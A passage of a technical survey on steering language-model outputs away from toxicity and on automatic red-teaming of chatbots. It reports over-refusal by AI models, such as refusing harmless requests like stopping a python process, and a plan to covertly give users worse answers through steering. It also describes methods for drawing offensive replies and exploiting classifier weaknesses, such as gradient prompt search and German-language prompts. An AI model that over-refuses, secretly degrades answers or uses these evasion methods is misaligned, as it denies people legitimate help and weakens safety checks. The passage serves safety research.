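| Blender | 19.6% | 24.2% |

Training on inoffensive replies made DialoGPT less offensive but more likely to agree with an offensive comment. Of the four models that human raters judged, Blender had the lowest share of offensive replies (13.6%) but the highest share that agreed (26.0%). It often began its replies with phrases such as "I know right?". Baheti and colleagues did not test PPLM or GeDi, but a toxicity guide would be unlikely to suppress such a phrase. The standard toxicity test would also miss the agreement, because Perspective API scores the continuation without the prompt.

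False claims and dangerous instructions are even harder for a toxicity guide to detect, since they can be polite. Advice to take twice the safe dose of a medicine may differ from the correct advice by only one number. Private data, such as a stranger's phone number, is hard to detect for the same reason. Welbl and colleagues mention incorrect medical information and disinformation that misleads voters as harms outside the usual definitions of toxicity.

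### Better labels, separate guides and weaker steering

One way to reduce wrong suppression is to improve the labels, for example by telling labellers which dialect they are reading. Another is to train the classifier to ignore dialect. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) did this with adversarial training, which penalises a classifier for relying on features that reveal the dialect. This substantially reduced false positives on AAE with little loss of accuracy. But Xu and colleagues wrote a year later that even the best methods for removing such bias were still far from perfect.

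*Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Faal, Schmitt and Yu, 2022) used a less biased classifier to fine-tune the smallest GPT-2. The resulting model did better than earlier methods on automatic measures of toxicity, including with prompts about gender, race and religion. These measures can make the same mistakes as the classifier, so human ratings would be stronger evidence. Because this method retrains the model, the results don't show how well a less biased guide would work in PPLM or GeDi.

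Less biased labels don't help with harms that the labels never covered. For these, Welbl and colleagues recommended dividing toxicity into types and testing each one separately. The DialoGPT results support this, since agreement with offensive comments fell only when Baheti and colleagues controlled for it specifically. Human raters found a smaller improvement than the classifier did, and the classifier had missed many replies that agreed. The raters found that the version trained on inoffensive and neutral replies agreed in 17.2% of cases, compared with 21.2% for plain DialoGPT.

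Using several guides also increases false positives. If five guides each wrongly suppressed 5% of harmless texts, and their mistakes were independent, together they would suppress about 23%.

Weaker steering helps if real signs of toxicity are much stronger than misleading ones. Suppose a slur is 1,000 times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, while an identity term is ten times as common. If GeDi's exponent were lowered from 30 to 10, the identity term appearing as the tenth token would keep about 30% of its probability relative to a neutral word, instead of 3%. The slur in the same position would keep only about 2% at the lower exponent. GeDi's filtering step, which these figures leave out, could still remove either word. Weaker steering also reduces the guide's effect on toxic prompts, where GeDi already had the least success, and it can't help with harms the guide doesn't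 detect.

### Over-suppression in current models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model predicts people's preferences. Its role in training is much like a guide's role during decoding, and it can have similar biases. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of replies in mainstream English and on the same pairs converted into AAE by a program. Accuracy was 4 percentage points lower on average for AAE, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. Even when the user's prompt was in AAE, the reward models tended to prefer a reply in mainstream English.

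The evidence for a general preference against African American English (AAE) is weaker. All 17 models gave lower scores to texts converted to AAE, but results were mixed for human-written texts, with slightly more models favouring AAE than mainstream English. Some of the effect may therefore come from the conversion. However, the human-written texts were mostly social media posts without prompts, which reward models don't normally score.

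In chatbots, over-suppression often means refusing harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", an ordinary question about stopping a program. It also notes that strengthening a model's safety training can make it refuse more of these requests. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace the problem to training examples that pair harmful requests with refusals. The model learns to associate refusal with the harmless wording in those requests as well as the harmful parts, much as a toxicity guide learns to penalise identity terms.

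Refusal rates vary widely between models. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with biology research prompts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time on benign prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro refused less than 1% of the time across all prompts. There were only 12 benign prompts, each run five times. Some of these refusals may also reflect a deliberate policy of caution about biology rather than a mistake about wording.

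Context that should make a request look more legitimate can make models more likely to refuse it. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that small models refused more harmless requests when the prompt set a legal context. It also describes a study of cybersecurity requests in which models refused more often when users said they had permission.

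## Later steering methods and how they differ from GeDi and PPLM

Most later methods, like GeDi, change the next-token probabilities but not the base model's internal state. Depending on the method, the signal for these changes comes from a classifier for unfinished text, a pair of language models, a reward score or the base model's own representation of the text. Activation steering is closer to PPLM because it changes the internal state, but it does so without computing gradients during generation.

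### A classifier for unfinished text

GeDi's guide scores the text so far, and PPLM looks only one token ahead. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a classifier to predict whether the finished text will have the attribute. They then applied Bayes' rule at each token:

p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁, a) ∝ p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) · p(a | x₁…xₜ)

The classifier was trained on fragments of labelled texts. Each fragment runs from the start of a text to one of its tokens and has the label of the whole text. A formal letter of 100 tokens therefore provides 100 examples, all labelled formal, including the one containing only the first token.

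This lets FUDGE prepare for words that come later. When Yang and Klein steered GPT-2 toward space, it wrote about a "mysterious ship". "Ship" wasn't on the topic's word list, but it led easily to "Earth", which was. In a harder test, GPT-2 had to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with a line that had the right metre, rhymed and ended a sentence. FUDGE succeeded in 44% of cases, a fine-tuned model in 21% and PPLM in none. Yang and Klein suspected that PPLM failed because its small classifiers couldn't easily extract metre and rhyme from GPT-2's last layer.

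Like GeDi, FUDGE needs only the base model's output probabilities, but its classifier has to process each candidate token separately. Yang and Klein limited the computation by scoring only the 200 most likely tokens. Their experiments covered poetry, topics and formality, but not toxicity.

### An expert and an anti-expert

DExperts, the method that did better than GeDi in Liu and colleagues' toxicity test, uses two fine-tuned copies of GPT-2. The "expert" learned from about 1.4 million non-toxic comments and the "anti-expert" from about 160,000 toxic ones. At each token, Liu and colleagues add the expert's logits to the base model's and subtract the anti-expert's:

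p(xₜ) = softmax( z + α · (z⁺ − z⁻) )

Here z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and α sets the steering strength. Liu and colleagues used an α of 2 to reduce toxicity. The formula is equivalent to multiplying the base model's probability by (p⁺ / p⁻)^α, where p⁺ and p⁻ are the expert's and anti-expert's probabilities.

GeDi also compares two predictions, but it divides the first by the sum of both, p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻), so its score can't exceed 1. The table applies both formulas to invented probabilities for the next word after "My neighbour is". Both formulas use an exponent of 2, and the GeDi column leaves out the earlier text, the division by length and the filtering step.

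| Next word | Base model | Expert | Anti-expert | After DExperts | After GeDi's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | 50% | 20% | 5% | 96% | 81% |
| away | 30% | 10% | 10% | 4% | 19% |
| an insult | 20% | 1% | 20% | 0.006% | 0.1% |

Log probabilities can replace logits here because, within each model, the two differ by the same amount for every word. For "kind", the log probabilities are −0.69 for the base model, −1.61 for the expert and −3.00 for the anti-expert. The expert's is 1.39 higher than the anti-expert's. Doubling this difference and adding it to −0.69 gives 2.08, and e^2.08 is 8.0. The same calculation gives 0.30 for "away" and 0.0005 for the insult. The total is about 8.30, so the probability of "kind" is 8.0 divided by 8.30, or 96%.

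Both formulas almost eliminate the insult, but DExperts multiplies the probability of "kind" relative to the neutral word "away" by 16, while GeDi's formula multiplies it by 2.6. With an exponent of 2, GeDi's formula can raise a word's probability relative to a neutral word by at most a factor of 4, whereas DExperts has no such limit. DExperts therefore steers the text toward words to which the expert assigns high probability, as well as away from toxic ones. To limit this effect, Liu and colleagues discard the base model's unlikely tokens before applying the experts.

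DExperts also compares only the predictions for the next token, so its effect doesn't fade as the text gets longer, as GeDi's does.

Liu and colleagues found that DExperts could reduce toxicity to about GeDi's level after three minutes of fine-tuning on about 650 toxic comments. This could make it practical to build a separate guide for a type of harm with few labelled examples. DExperts also worked on Ada, a version of GPT-3 accessed through OpenAI's API, lowering the toxicity probability for non-toxic prompts from 0.515 to 0.111.

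### Steering by expected reward

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, replaced the attribute with a reward, a number that says how good a finished reply is. Their rule is

p(xₜ) ∝ p_LM(xₜ) · e^(λ · V(x₁…xₜ))

The value function V gives the average reward that the finished reply would receive if the base model continued from this point without steering. If one candidate has a value of 0.9, another has 0.4 and λ is 5, the rule multiplies the first candidate's probability relative to the second by about 12. Mudgal and colleagues proved that this rule gives the best trade-off at each token between expected reward and KL divergence from the base model. PPLM needed two separate safeguards to stay close to the base model, whereas this rule has closeness built into its formula.

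The value function can also choose between short passages. In this blockwise version of rejection sampling, the base model writes several continuations of a fixed number of tokens, the program keeps the one with the highest value, and the process repeats. A chatbot can show each block as soon as the program chooses it. Mudgal and colleagues needed up to ten times fewer samples to reach the same reward as choosing among whole replies.

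*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) used a similar formula, softmax(z + β · ρ), where ρ is a reward between 0 and 1 for the text plus each candidate token. Its contribution was mainly to reduce the computation required. The reward model processes text in one direction only, so adding a token doesn't change the calculations for earlier tokens. The program can store those calculations and process only the new candidate each time.

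Deng and Raffel also estimated the total compute needed to generate text with each method, using GPT-2 Small as the guide for methods that need one.

| Method | GPT-2 Large as base model | LLaMA 65B as base model |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1 | 1 |
| PPLM | 4.0 | 4.00 |
| GeDi | 1.9 | 1.01 |
| DExperts | 3.0 | 1.02 |
| Reward-augmented decoding | 3.4 | 1.03 |

With a large base model, a small separate guide adds almost no computation in relative terms, but PPLM still adds a lot. These comparisons are calculated rather than timed, and they understate PPLM's slowdown. Krause and colleagues measured PPLM as about 52 times slower than unsteered GPT2-XL.

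### Filtering the candidates of an instruction-tuned model

All of these methods adjust the probabilities even when the base model was about to write something harmless. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this. Its value function estimates how likely the finished reply is to be safe. The program draws a token from the base model and accepts it if its value is at least a threshold *c*. Otherwise it draws again, and if every candidate in a batch fails, it takes the one with the highest value. Tokens that meet the threshold keep their original relative probabilities.

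With a perfect value function, the share of safe replies that the filter changes can't exceed

c / (1 − c) · average of (1 − p) / p

where *p* is the base model's chance of replying safely to a given prompt, and the average covers the prompts behind its safe replies. If *p* is 90% for every prompt, a threshold of 0.3 affects at most 4.8% of safe replies, while a threshold of 0.8 could affect up to 44%. Real value functions make mistakes, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold with a separate collection of safe replies.

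They tested the method with small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the share of replies that a language model judged harmless on three collections of prompts. The last column shows the share of safe replies that the researchers allowed the filter to change.

| Prompts | Unsteered | Controlled decoding | Value-filtered decoding | Safe replies it may change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
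| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 45% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 65% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 85% |

The method greatly improves on the unsteered model, but it allows a lot of interference for a method meant to avoid it. The changes don't necessarily make replies worse, though. On HH-RLHF replies that were already safe, Einbinder and colleagues found no significant loss of helpfulness with their method, while the three methods they compared it with all reduced helpfulness.

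The lead over controlled decoding is less certain. Only the difference on PKU-SafeRLHF is clearly larger than chance would produce, and controlled decoding ran at the weakest of the five strengths the researchers tried elsewhere. The same Llama model provided the safety labels for training the value function and judged the results, so the filter may partly have learned to match that model's judgments. Running the filter took about as much computation as running the other methods.

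### Using the model's own representation

PPLM's classifier used information about toxicity that the base model's hidden states already contain. In *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the same information without gradients, in a method called self-disciplined autoregressive sampling (SASA).

Ko and colleagues ran about two million labelled comments through the base model and recorded the hidden state at the end of each. From the averages and spread of the toxic and non-toxic groups, they calculated a flat boundary between them. During generation, SASA measures how far each candidate would put the text from this boundary:

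m = w · (h − b) / ‖w‖

Here *h* is the hidden state after adding the candidate, *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages, and *w* is the direction that best separates the groups. A positive *m* means the text is on the non-toxic side. SASA then chooses the next token from softmax(z + β · softmax(m)). The inner softmax turns the candidates' *m* values into shares that add up to 1. Each share can be tiny, which helps explain why Ko and colleagues used β as high as 500. SASA uses the hidden states only to decide how to change the output, whereas PPLM changes the hidden states themselves.

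Ko and colleagues tested SASA on the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts that most reliably lead to toxic text. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SASA lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.727 to 0.234 and the toxicity probability over 25 continuations from 0.892 to 0.171. They didn't report perplexity with these results. With Llama-2 7B, which has no instruction tuning, SASA lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.87 to 0.426 and raised perplexity from 5.28 to 7.20. Reward-augmented decoding lowered toxicity to 0.481, with a perplexity of 7.33. Generation took 3.1 hours with SASA, 2.9 hours without steering and 5.6 hours with reward-augmented decoding, though none of the programs had been optimised for speed.

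These results show that steering can still reduce toxicity in a model with safety training. But continuing a hostile sentence from the web is an unusual task for a chatbot. Ko and colleagues also derived the boundary from the kind of labelled comments that biased earlier guides, and they counted a comment as toxic if its label was above zero.

These methods are hard to rank against GeDi and PPLM because researchers often copy older figures into new tables. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists a toxicity probability of 0.254 for unsteered GPT-2 Large and 0.518 for PPLM, which makes PPLM appear to double toxicity. The PPLM figure matches Liu and colleagues' result, but they measured 0.520 for the unsteered model. Similarly, Ko and colleagues give a perplexity of 6.62 for unsteered GPT-2 Large, while Liu and colleagues measured 25.45, so SASA's perplexity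 figures aren't comparable with the 32.41 listed for DExperts in the same table.

### Adding a fixed vector

Activation steering changes the hidden states directly. Researchers record a model's hidden states on two contrasting sets of examples, such as polite and rude replies, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a vector *v*, a fixed list of numbers, which they add at one or more layers while the model writes:

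h ← h + α · v

PPLM computes a new steering direction for every token, using several backward passes through the model. Activation steering computes the direction once, in advance, so steering each token takes only an addition per layer. However, it applies the same direction even when the text doesn't need steering.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a version that acts only when needed, called activation capping. Its vector points from other characters the model can play toward its usual role as an assistant. The rule is

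h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the hidden state lies in the assistant direction and τ is a minimum. If the minimum is 4 and the hidden state measures 1, the rule raises it to 4, but it leaves a hidden state that measures 6 unchanged.

The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts designed to get harmful answers by assigning the model a different character. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers used these same tests to choose the best of many combinations of layers and minimums, so the results may somewhat overstate how well capping works. The chosen settings also reduced harmful replies in several long conversations.

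A fixed minimum may not suit every user, since *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that minimums set with English text don't transfer to other languages. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) also found that steering with vectors for traits unrelated to safety can weaken a model's refusals.

### Who has to keep the guide on

Like GeDi and PPLM, these methods work only if whoever runs the model (the operator) keeps them on. The operator has to do different things for the main types of safeguard.

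| Safeguard | What the operator needs | What a user with the weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | The weights and training data, before release | Retrain or edit the model |
| Input and output classifiers | The text, and usually a second model | Leave out the classifier |
| Guides that use output probabilities (GeDi, FUDGE, DExperts) | A guide model and the base model's probabilities at every token | Use ordinary decoding |
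| Guides that use the internal state (PPLM, SASA, activation steering) | The weights and software that can access the hidden states | Use ordinary decoding |

Safety training adds no work for the operator at each reply, and anyone who copies the weights also gets its effects. Downloads of open weights normally don't include the other safeguards, which are separate programs. A fixed steering vector is a partial exception because a developer could build it into the weights as a constant, though a user who found it could subtract it.

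A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can choose which users have safeguards applied. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two products with the same weights. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers for high-risk subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went to a small number of vetted partners.

### What deployed systems use

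In their published accounts of their safeguards, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe trained refusals, classifiers and monitors, but not guides that reweight candidate tokens as GeDi does. The companies don't disclose every detail, so they may still use such guides.

When Fable 5's classifiers detect a restricted subject, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that an earlier set of classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

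*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reduced this kind of computation with probes, small classifiers that use the model's hidden states. The probes screen every exchange, and a separate language model checks only the suspicious ones. This combination could resist attacks better than the separate model alone, with about a hundredth of the computation. Google also uses probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains.

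OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) lists trained refusals, safety classifiers in the system around the model, and offline detection of misuse. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI had added "activation classifiers" to that system to detect cyber abuse. Other classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. According to OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, this monitoring covers all of the model's external tool use and requires significant computation.

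These probes closely resemble PPLM's one-layer classifier, but the companies use them to detect harm rather than to change the next word. One likely reason is that a detector only has to flag a dangerous request, after which the system can refuse or switch models. Steering would require a safe alternative at every token, which is difficult when the harm lies in correct technical instructions rather than in particular words.

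Some detectors work token by token. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an open classifier that labels each new token as safe, unsafe or controversial, so that the surrounding software can interrupt the reply. The classifier doesn't change the language model's token probabilities. *SentGuard* (2026) proposes checking after each sentence instead. Checking every token takes a lot of compute and often means judging an incomplete thought, while checking the whole reply comes too late to stop it.

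Anthropic briefly named steering as a safeguard in a commercial product. In the first version of the Fable 5 system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic said it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests for help with developing frontier language models. It would do this without telling the user, through methods "such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Interconnects objected that people couldn't trust a model that might give them worse answers without warning. A steered reply looks like any other, whereas a refusal or a switch to another model can come with a notice. On 11 June 2026, two days after the release, Anthropic replaced this safeguard with a classifier that hands such requests to an Opus model.

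## Steering as a way to find offensive output

An attacker could reverse PPLM to make a model's output more toxic, but Dathathri and colleagues considered such risks inherent to general-purpose technologies and expected their work to do more good than harm. Testers can also steer toward harmful output to find a model's failures. Steering the target model's replies gives different evidence about the risk to users than steering the questions it is asked.

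### Steering the replies or the questions

Steering the replies exaggerates how often users would see toxic text. PPLM may also put the model into internal states that no prompt would produce, so users might be unable to get the same text.

If a guide changes only the token probabilities, as GeDi does, the tester can try to correct for the exaggeration. Let p(x) be the probability of a text without steering and q(x) its probability with steering. The unsteered rate of toxic text is the average, over many steered texts, of

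t(x) · p(x) / q(x)

where t(x) is 1 if the text is toxic and 0 if it isn't. In the example about the neighbour, steering raised the insult's probability from 20% to 92%. Each steered insult therefore counts as 0.20 / 0.92, or about 0.22, and 92% of 0.22 is the original 20%. The correction is unreliable for long texts because the ratios for individual tokens multiply. A text with five such tokens counts as only 0.0005, so a few texts with unusually high weights can determine the whole estimate. It also misses toxic text containing any token that GeDi's filter discarded.

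Steering the questions leaves the target unchanged, so any user could get the same harmful reply by asking the same question. This is better evidence of a problem in the released model. But the share of test questions that lead to harmful replies isn't the share that users would experience, which is

Σ (chance that a user asks question x) · (chance of a harmful reply to x)

How often a type of question appears in a test depends on the question generator, not on how often users ask it. Suppose one type gets an offensive reply 40% of the time, but only one in 100,000 user questions is of that type. That type would cause four offensive replies per million user questions, however common it was in the test.

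If a test of 500,000 independent questions produced no harmful replies, the true rate of harmful replies to questions from that generator would very probably be below 0.0006%. That estimate wouldn't cover questions the generator never writes or harms the classifier misses. Perez and colleagues also point out that developers have to defend against every attack, while an attacker needs only one to succeed.

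### A language model that writes the questions

Perez and colleagues tested Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, a chatbot made from DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model and a handwritten prompt. They also used Gopher to generate the questions. To detect offensive replies, they used a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher fine-tuned on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, in which paid people tried to provoke chatbots. This classifier used both the question and the reply. Perspective API and other classifiers that didn't use the conversation as context were inaccurate at this task.

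The researchers generated questions in four ways:

- For zero-shot generation, they gave Gopher the beginning of a numbered list of questions to ask someone. It continued the list, and they collected 500,000 different questions.
- For few-shot generation, they added five of those questions to the prompt as examples. The chance of choosing a question was proportional to e^(r/T), where *r* is the classifier's estimate that the reply was offensive and *T* is 0.1. A question with an *r* of 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to become an example as one with an *r* of 0.1.
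- For supervised learning, they fine-tuned Gopher on zero-shot questions that had led to offensive replies.
- For reinforcement learning, they trained the fine-tuned model further with a reward of −log(1 − r), which is 0.7 for an *r* of 0.5 and 4.6 for an *r* of 0.99.

Reinforcement learning can make a model repeat whichever question earns the highest reward. To limit this, Perez and colleagues added a penalty on KL divergence from the fine-tuned model, much as PPLM does to stay close to its base model. They weighted the penalty by α, set to 0.4, 0.35 or 0.3, and the reward by 1 − α. None of the four methods steers during decoding; they use prompting and training, instead of a guide, to make certain questions more likely.

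| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
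| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| People (Bot-Adversarial Dialogue) | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences a question shares with the other questions, so a higher score means less variety.

The chatbot was the same in every row, but its share of offensive replies ranged from 3.7% to 42.3%. None of these figures is its rate in ordinary use. The highest rate, with α at 0.3, came from repetitive questions, 78% of which contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Thousands of offensive replies to versions of one question may reveal only one weakness. Zero-shot generation needed more questions for each failure, but its 18,444 offensive replies came from much more varied questions.

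Reinforcement learning with α at 0.4 was about as effective as the human questioners at drawing offensive replies. Its questions were almost as varied, and far fewer of them were offensive. Of the offensive replies to human questions, 26% followed an inoffensive question, compared with 84% for zero-shot generation and 63% for reinforcement learning. (The paper attributes the reinforcement-learning figures to an α of 0.3, but they add up only for 0.4.) Failures after inoffensive questions matter more for ordinary users, and the chatbot can't simply be echoing the user's rudeness in those cases.

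Zero-shot questions written by a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher also led to offensive replies, 4.3% of the time. Lowering *T* to 0.001 in few-shot generation raised this to 13.4% with almost no loss of variety, but 36.1% of the questions were then offensive themselves, so some of the increase probably came from more openly provocative questions.

### Patterns in the offensive replies

Perez and colleagues sorted the zero-shot questions that had led to offensive replies into 100 groups with similar wording. Questions in one group asked the chatbot to imagine stealing something or acting without consequences, and it tended to play along. Questions in other groups asked about its favourite things or embarrassing moments, and it gave vulgar answers.

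The researchers also looked for phrases common in offensive replies. For example, the classifier flagged 82.2% of the replies containing "an idiot". They traced one joke about dyslexic people to the training data, where it appeared 546 times. Of the 100 phrases most strongly linked to offensive replies, 37 never appeared in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, which suggests the human testers missed some of these failures.

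Some findings suggested specific fixes. Developers could remove the joke from the training data of later models, or add examples to the chatbot's prompt in which a speaker rejects the premise of a question. They could also block certain phrases during decoding, which is a crude form of steering.

In another test, Gopher generated 10,000 group names and 100,000 question templates to insert them into. The chatbot was more often offensive about white men and some other majority groups than about Jains or Sufi Muslims. Perez and colleagues thought the chatbot's own prompt caused this, since it seemed to make the chatbot favour minority groups whose values matched the prompt. Generating the names meant they didn't have to list the groups in advance, but some names were useless, such as "Gnomes" and "people who like brunch". They therefore recommended using the results only as suggestions for people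 to review.

Perez and colleagues also had Gopher hold conversations with the chatbot, in which each side spoke up to eight times. When they prompted Gopher to be provocative, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. A reply was also more likely to be offensive if earlier ones had been. Tests with single questions miss these failures. They also used generated questions to look for leaked personal data.

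All these results depend on the classifier's accuracy. If it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies, more than half of the 18,444 zero-shot failures would actually be harmless. Perez and colleagues recommended using an unreliable classifier only to find possible failures, then having people or other classifiers check them.

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example of such a mistake. Its method adds rewards for variety to reinforcement learning, and one of its targets was Meta's LLaMA2-7b-chat. One generated question was how to find out whether a cat is a good friend. The model replied that cats can't be friends with humans because they aren't sentient, and the classifier gave this reply a 99% probability of being toxic.

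In the same study, no human participant could get a reply that scored above 50%. The paper presents this as evidence that automatic red-teaming is effective. But a program rewarded for high scores can exploit the classifier's mistakes, while people usually look for text that is actually offensive. A fair comparison would need people to judge the replies obtained by both the program and the participants.

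Automatic red-teaming soon became its own research field. Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023), in *No Offense Taken*, built a pipeline based on the work of Perez and colleagues. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 120 papers on red-teaming and described the automatic methods as forms of search.

### Sending the gradient back to the prompt

Perez and colleagues used only the classifier's scores, so their method also worked with models whose weights the tester couldn't access. Gradients would also have shown how to change a question, not just whether it worked. The researchers noted that being able to compute gradients gives developers an advantage over outside attackers, and they encouraged others to develop methods that use this access.

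Yu and Sagae (2021), in *Automatically Exposing Problems with Neural Dialog Models*, had already tried this with the Blender chatbot. They trained a "trigger", a set of hidden states placed before the conversation, and left the chatbot's weights unchanged. With the trigger in place, Blender wrote the user's next message. They then removed the trigger and had the chatbot reply.

One version of the trigger used a classifier that, like PPLM's, reads the chatbot's hidden states. The gradient of its score for the reply went back to the trigger. PPLM computes new changes for every token, but Yu and Sagae trained the trigger once and reused it. Two other versions used reinforcement learning with the reward

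R = r(y) − KL(x) − w · r(x)

Here r(y) and r(x) are the classifier's scores for how unsafe the reply and the message are. KL(x) penalises messages that the ordinary chatbot would be unlikely to write. The last term penalises messages that are themselves unsafe, and one version left it out. People rated about 150 examples from each version.

| Version | Unsafe replies | Unsafe messages | Language quality (1 to 5) |
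|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 9.2% | 16.5% | 3.98 |
| Gradient | 21.7% | 27.0% | 3.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 22.4% | 23.7% | 3.53 |
| Reinforcement learning, unsafe messages penalised | 26.3% | 17.1% | 3.88 |

The version with the penalty nearly tripled the share of unsafe replies, while its messages were hardly more unsafe than ordinary ones. The increase is too large to be chance, though the differences between the three triggers could be. When measured by an automatic classifier, the increase with this version was much smaller, from 22.4% to 30.6%.

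Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024), in *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, used gradients to search for the words of a prompt directly. Their method, GBRT, minimises

L = p_safe(x̃, ỹ), where x̃ = G(x) and ỹ = G(p_LM(x̃))

The prompt *x* starts with equal probabilities for all tokens at each position. G turns probabilities into a blend of tokens, so x̃ is a blended prompt and ỹ is the target's blended reply. A classifier estimates the probability that the reply is safe, and the gradient of this estimate passes back through the classifier and the target to *x*, which is the only part that changes. When the search ends, the program takes the most probable token at each position.

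In PPLM, the gradient stops at the stored keys and values, so the model processes the same words differently. GBRT passes the gradient all the way back to the prompt, so the tester can type the resulting words into the unmodified model. Like PPLM, GBRT uses blends of tokens so that the gradient can pass through. It creates them with Gumbel softmax, which adds randomness but usually gives most of the weight to one token. Dathathri and colleagues had considered this technique for PPLM but expected it to slow down the updates.

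### More failures, but less readable prompts

Wichers and colleagues used a 2-billion-parameter version of LaMDA, Google's conversational model, as both the target and the classifier. During the search, prompts were six tokens long and replies were four. The researchers tested the basic method and three variations: one that hid the prompt from the classifier, one that penalised unlikely wording, and one that fine-tuned a language model to write the prompts. They also reproduced the reinforcement-learning method of Perez and colleagues.

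The researchers generated 200 prompts with each method and used a separate 8-billion-parameter classifier for the evaluation. The success columns show the share of prompts that were unique and led to a reply with an unsafe score above 0.9 from the classifier. Two of the researchers also rated the wording and toxicity of 50 prompts from each method.

| Method | Success, judged from reply | Success, judged from prompt and reply | Coherence of prompts (1 to 5) | Toxicity of prompts (1 to 5) |
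|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic GBRT | 12% | 33% | 1.73 | 3.16 |
| GBRT, unlikely wording penalised | 62% | 86% | 2.29 | 4.13 |
| GBRT, prompt hidden from classifier | 57% | 42% | 1.35 | 1.85 |
| GBRT, fine-tuned prompt writer | 19% | 20% | 2.89 | 4.54 |
| Reinforcement learning | 12% | 11% | 5.00 | 1.00 |

The best version of GBRT succeeded at least five times as often as reinforcement learning, but its prompts were mostly garbled and hostile. Their typical perplexity was about 2,800, compared with about 118 for the reinforcement-learning prompts, which were coherent, inoffensive and therefore more like questions from ordinary users. GBRT's prompts are better evidence of what an attacker with the model's weights could find.

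Reinforcement learning produced more repetitive prompts. Doubling the number of prompts from 200 to 400 increased successes only from 22 to 24. The two methods also found different kinds of prompts, so Wichers and colleagues suggested using both.

Gradients also make it easier to exploit a classifier's mistakes. Basic GBRT succeeded 71% of the time according to the classifier it had searched with, but only 33% according to a larger one. Some of its "unsafe" replies were fragments of web-page code. Hiding the prompt from the classifier stopped the search from making replies seem unsafe by putting hostile words in the prompt. This version succeeded 42% of the time according to the larger classifier and 24% according to the original.

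Writing prompts in German was another shortcut, because the classifiers were less accurate in that language. The fine-tuned prompt writer produced only German prompts, and translating the replies into English before scoring them reduced its success rate from 24% to 19%.

Wichers and colleagues then tested a version of LaMDA that they had fine-tuned to be safer. When only the reply was judged, reinforcement learning found no failures, while 20% of the prompts from basic GBRT produced one. Gradient search may therefore find weaknesses that remain after a model has learned to answer ordinary questions safely. Perez and colleagues tested Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, which relied on its prompt for good behaviour, so their success rates are weak evidence about chatbots with safety training.

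Wichers and colleagues also fine-tuned the target model on 224 of the most effective unreadable prompts, and basic GBRT's success rate fell from 33% to 2%. That result doesn't show whether the model became safer when asked ordinary questions.

GBRT needs the model's weights and a classifier that can supply gradients, so it can't test a model through an API. Because it generates only short replies, it may also miss harms that take longer to develop. Wichers and colleagues suggested replacing the classifier with a value function, like the one used in controlled decoding, that predicts the safety of the finished reply.

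### Steering text to test classifiers

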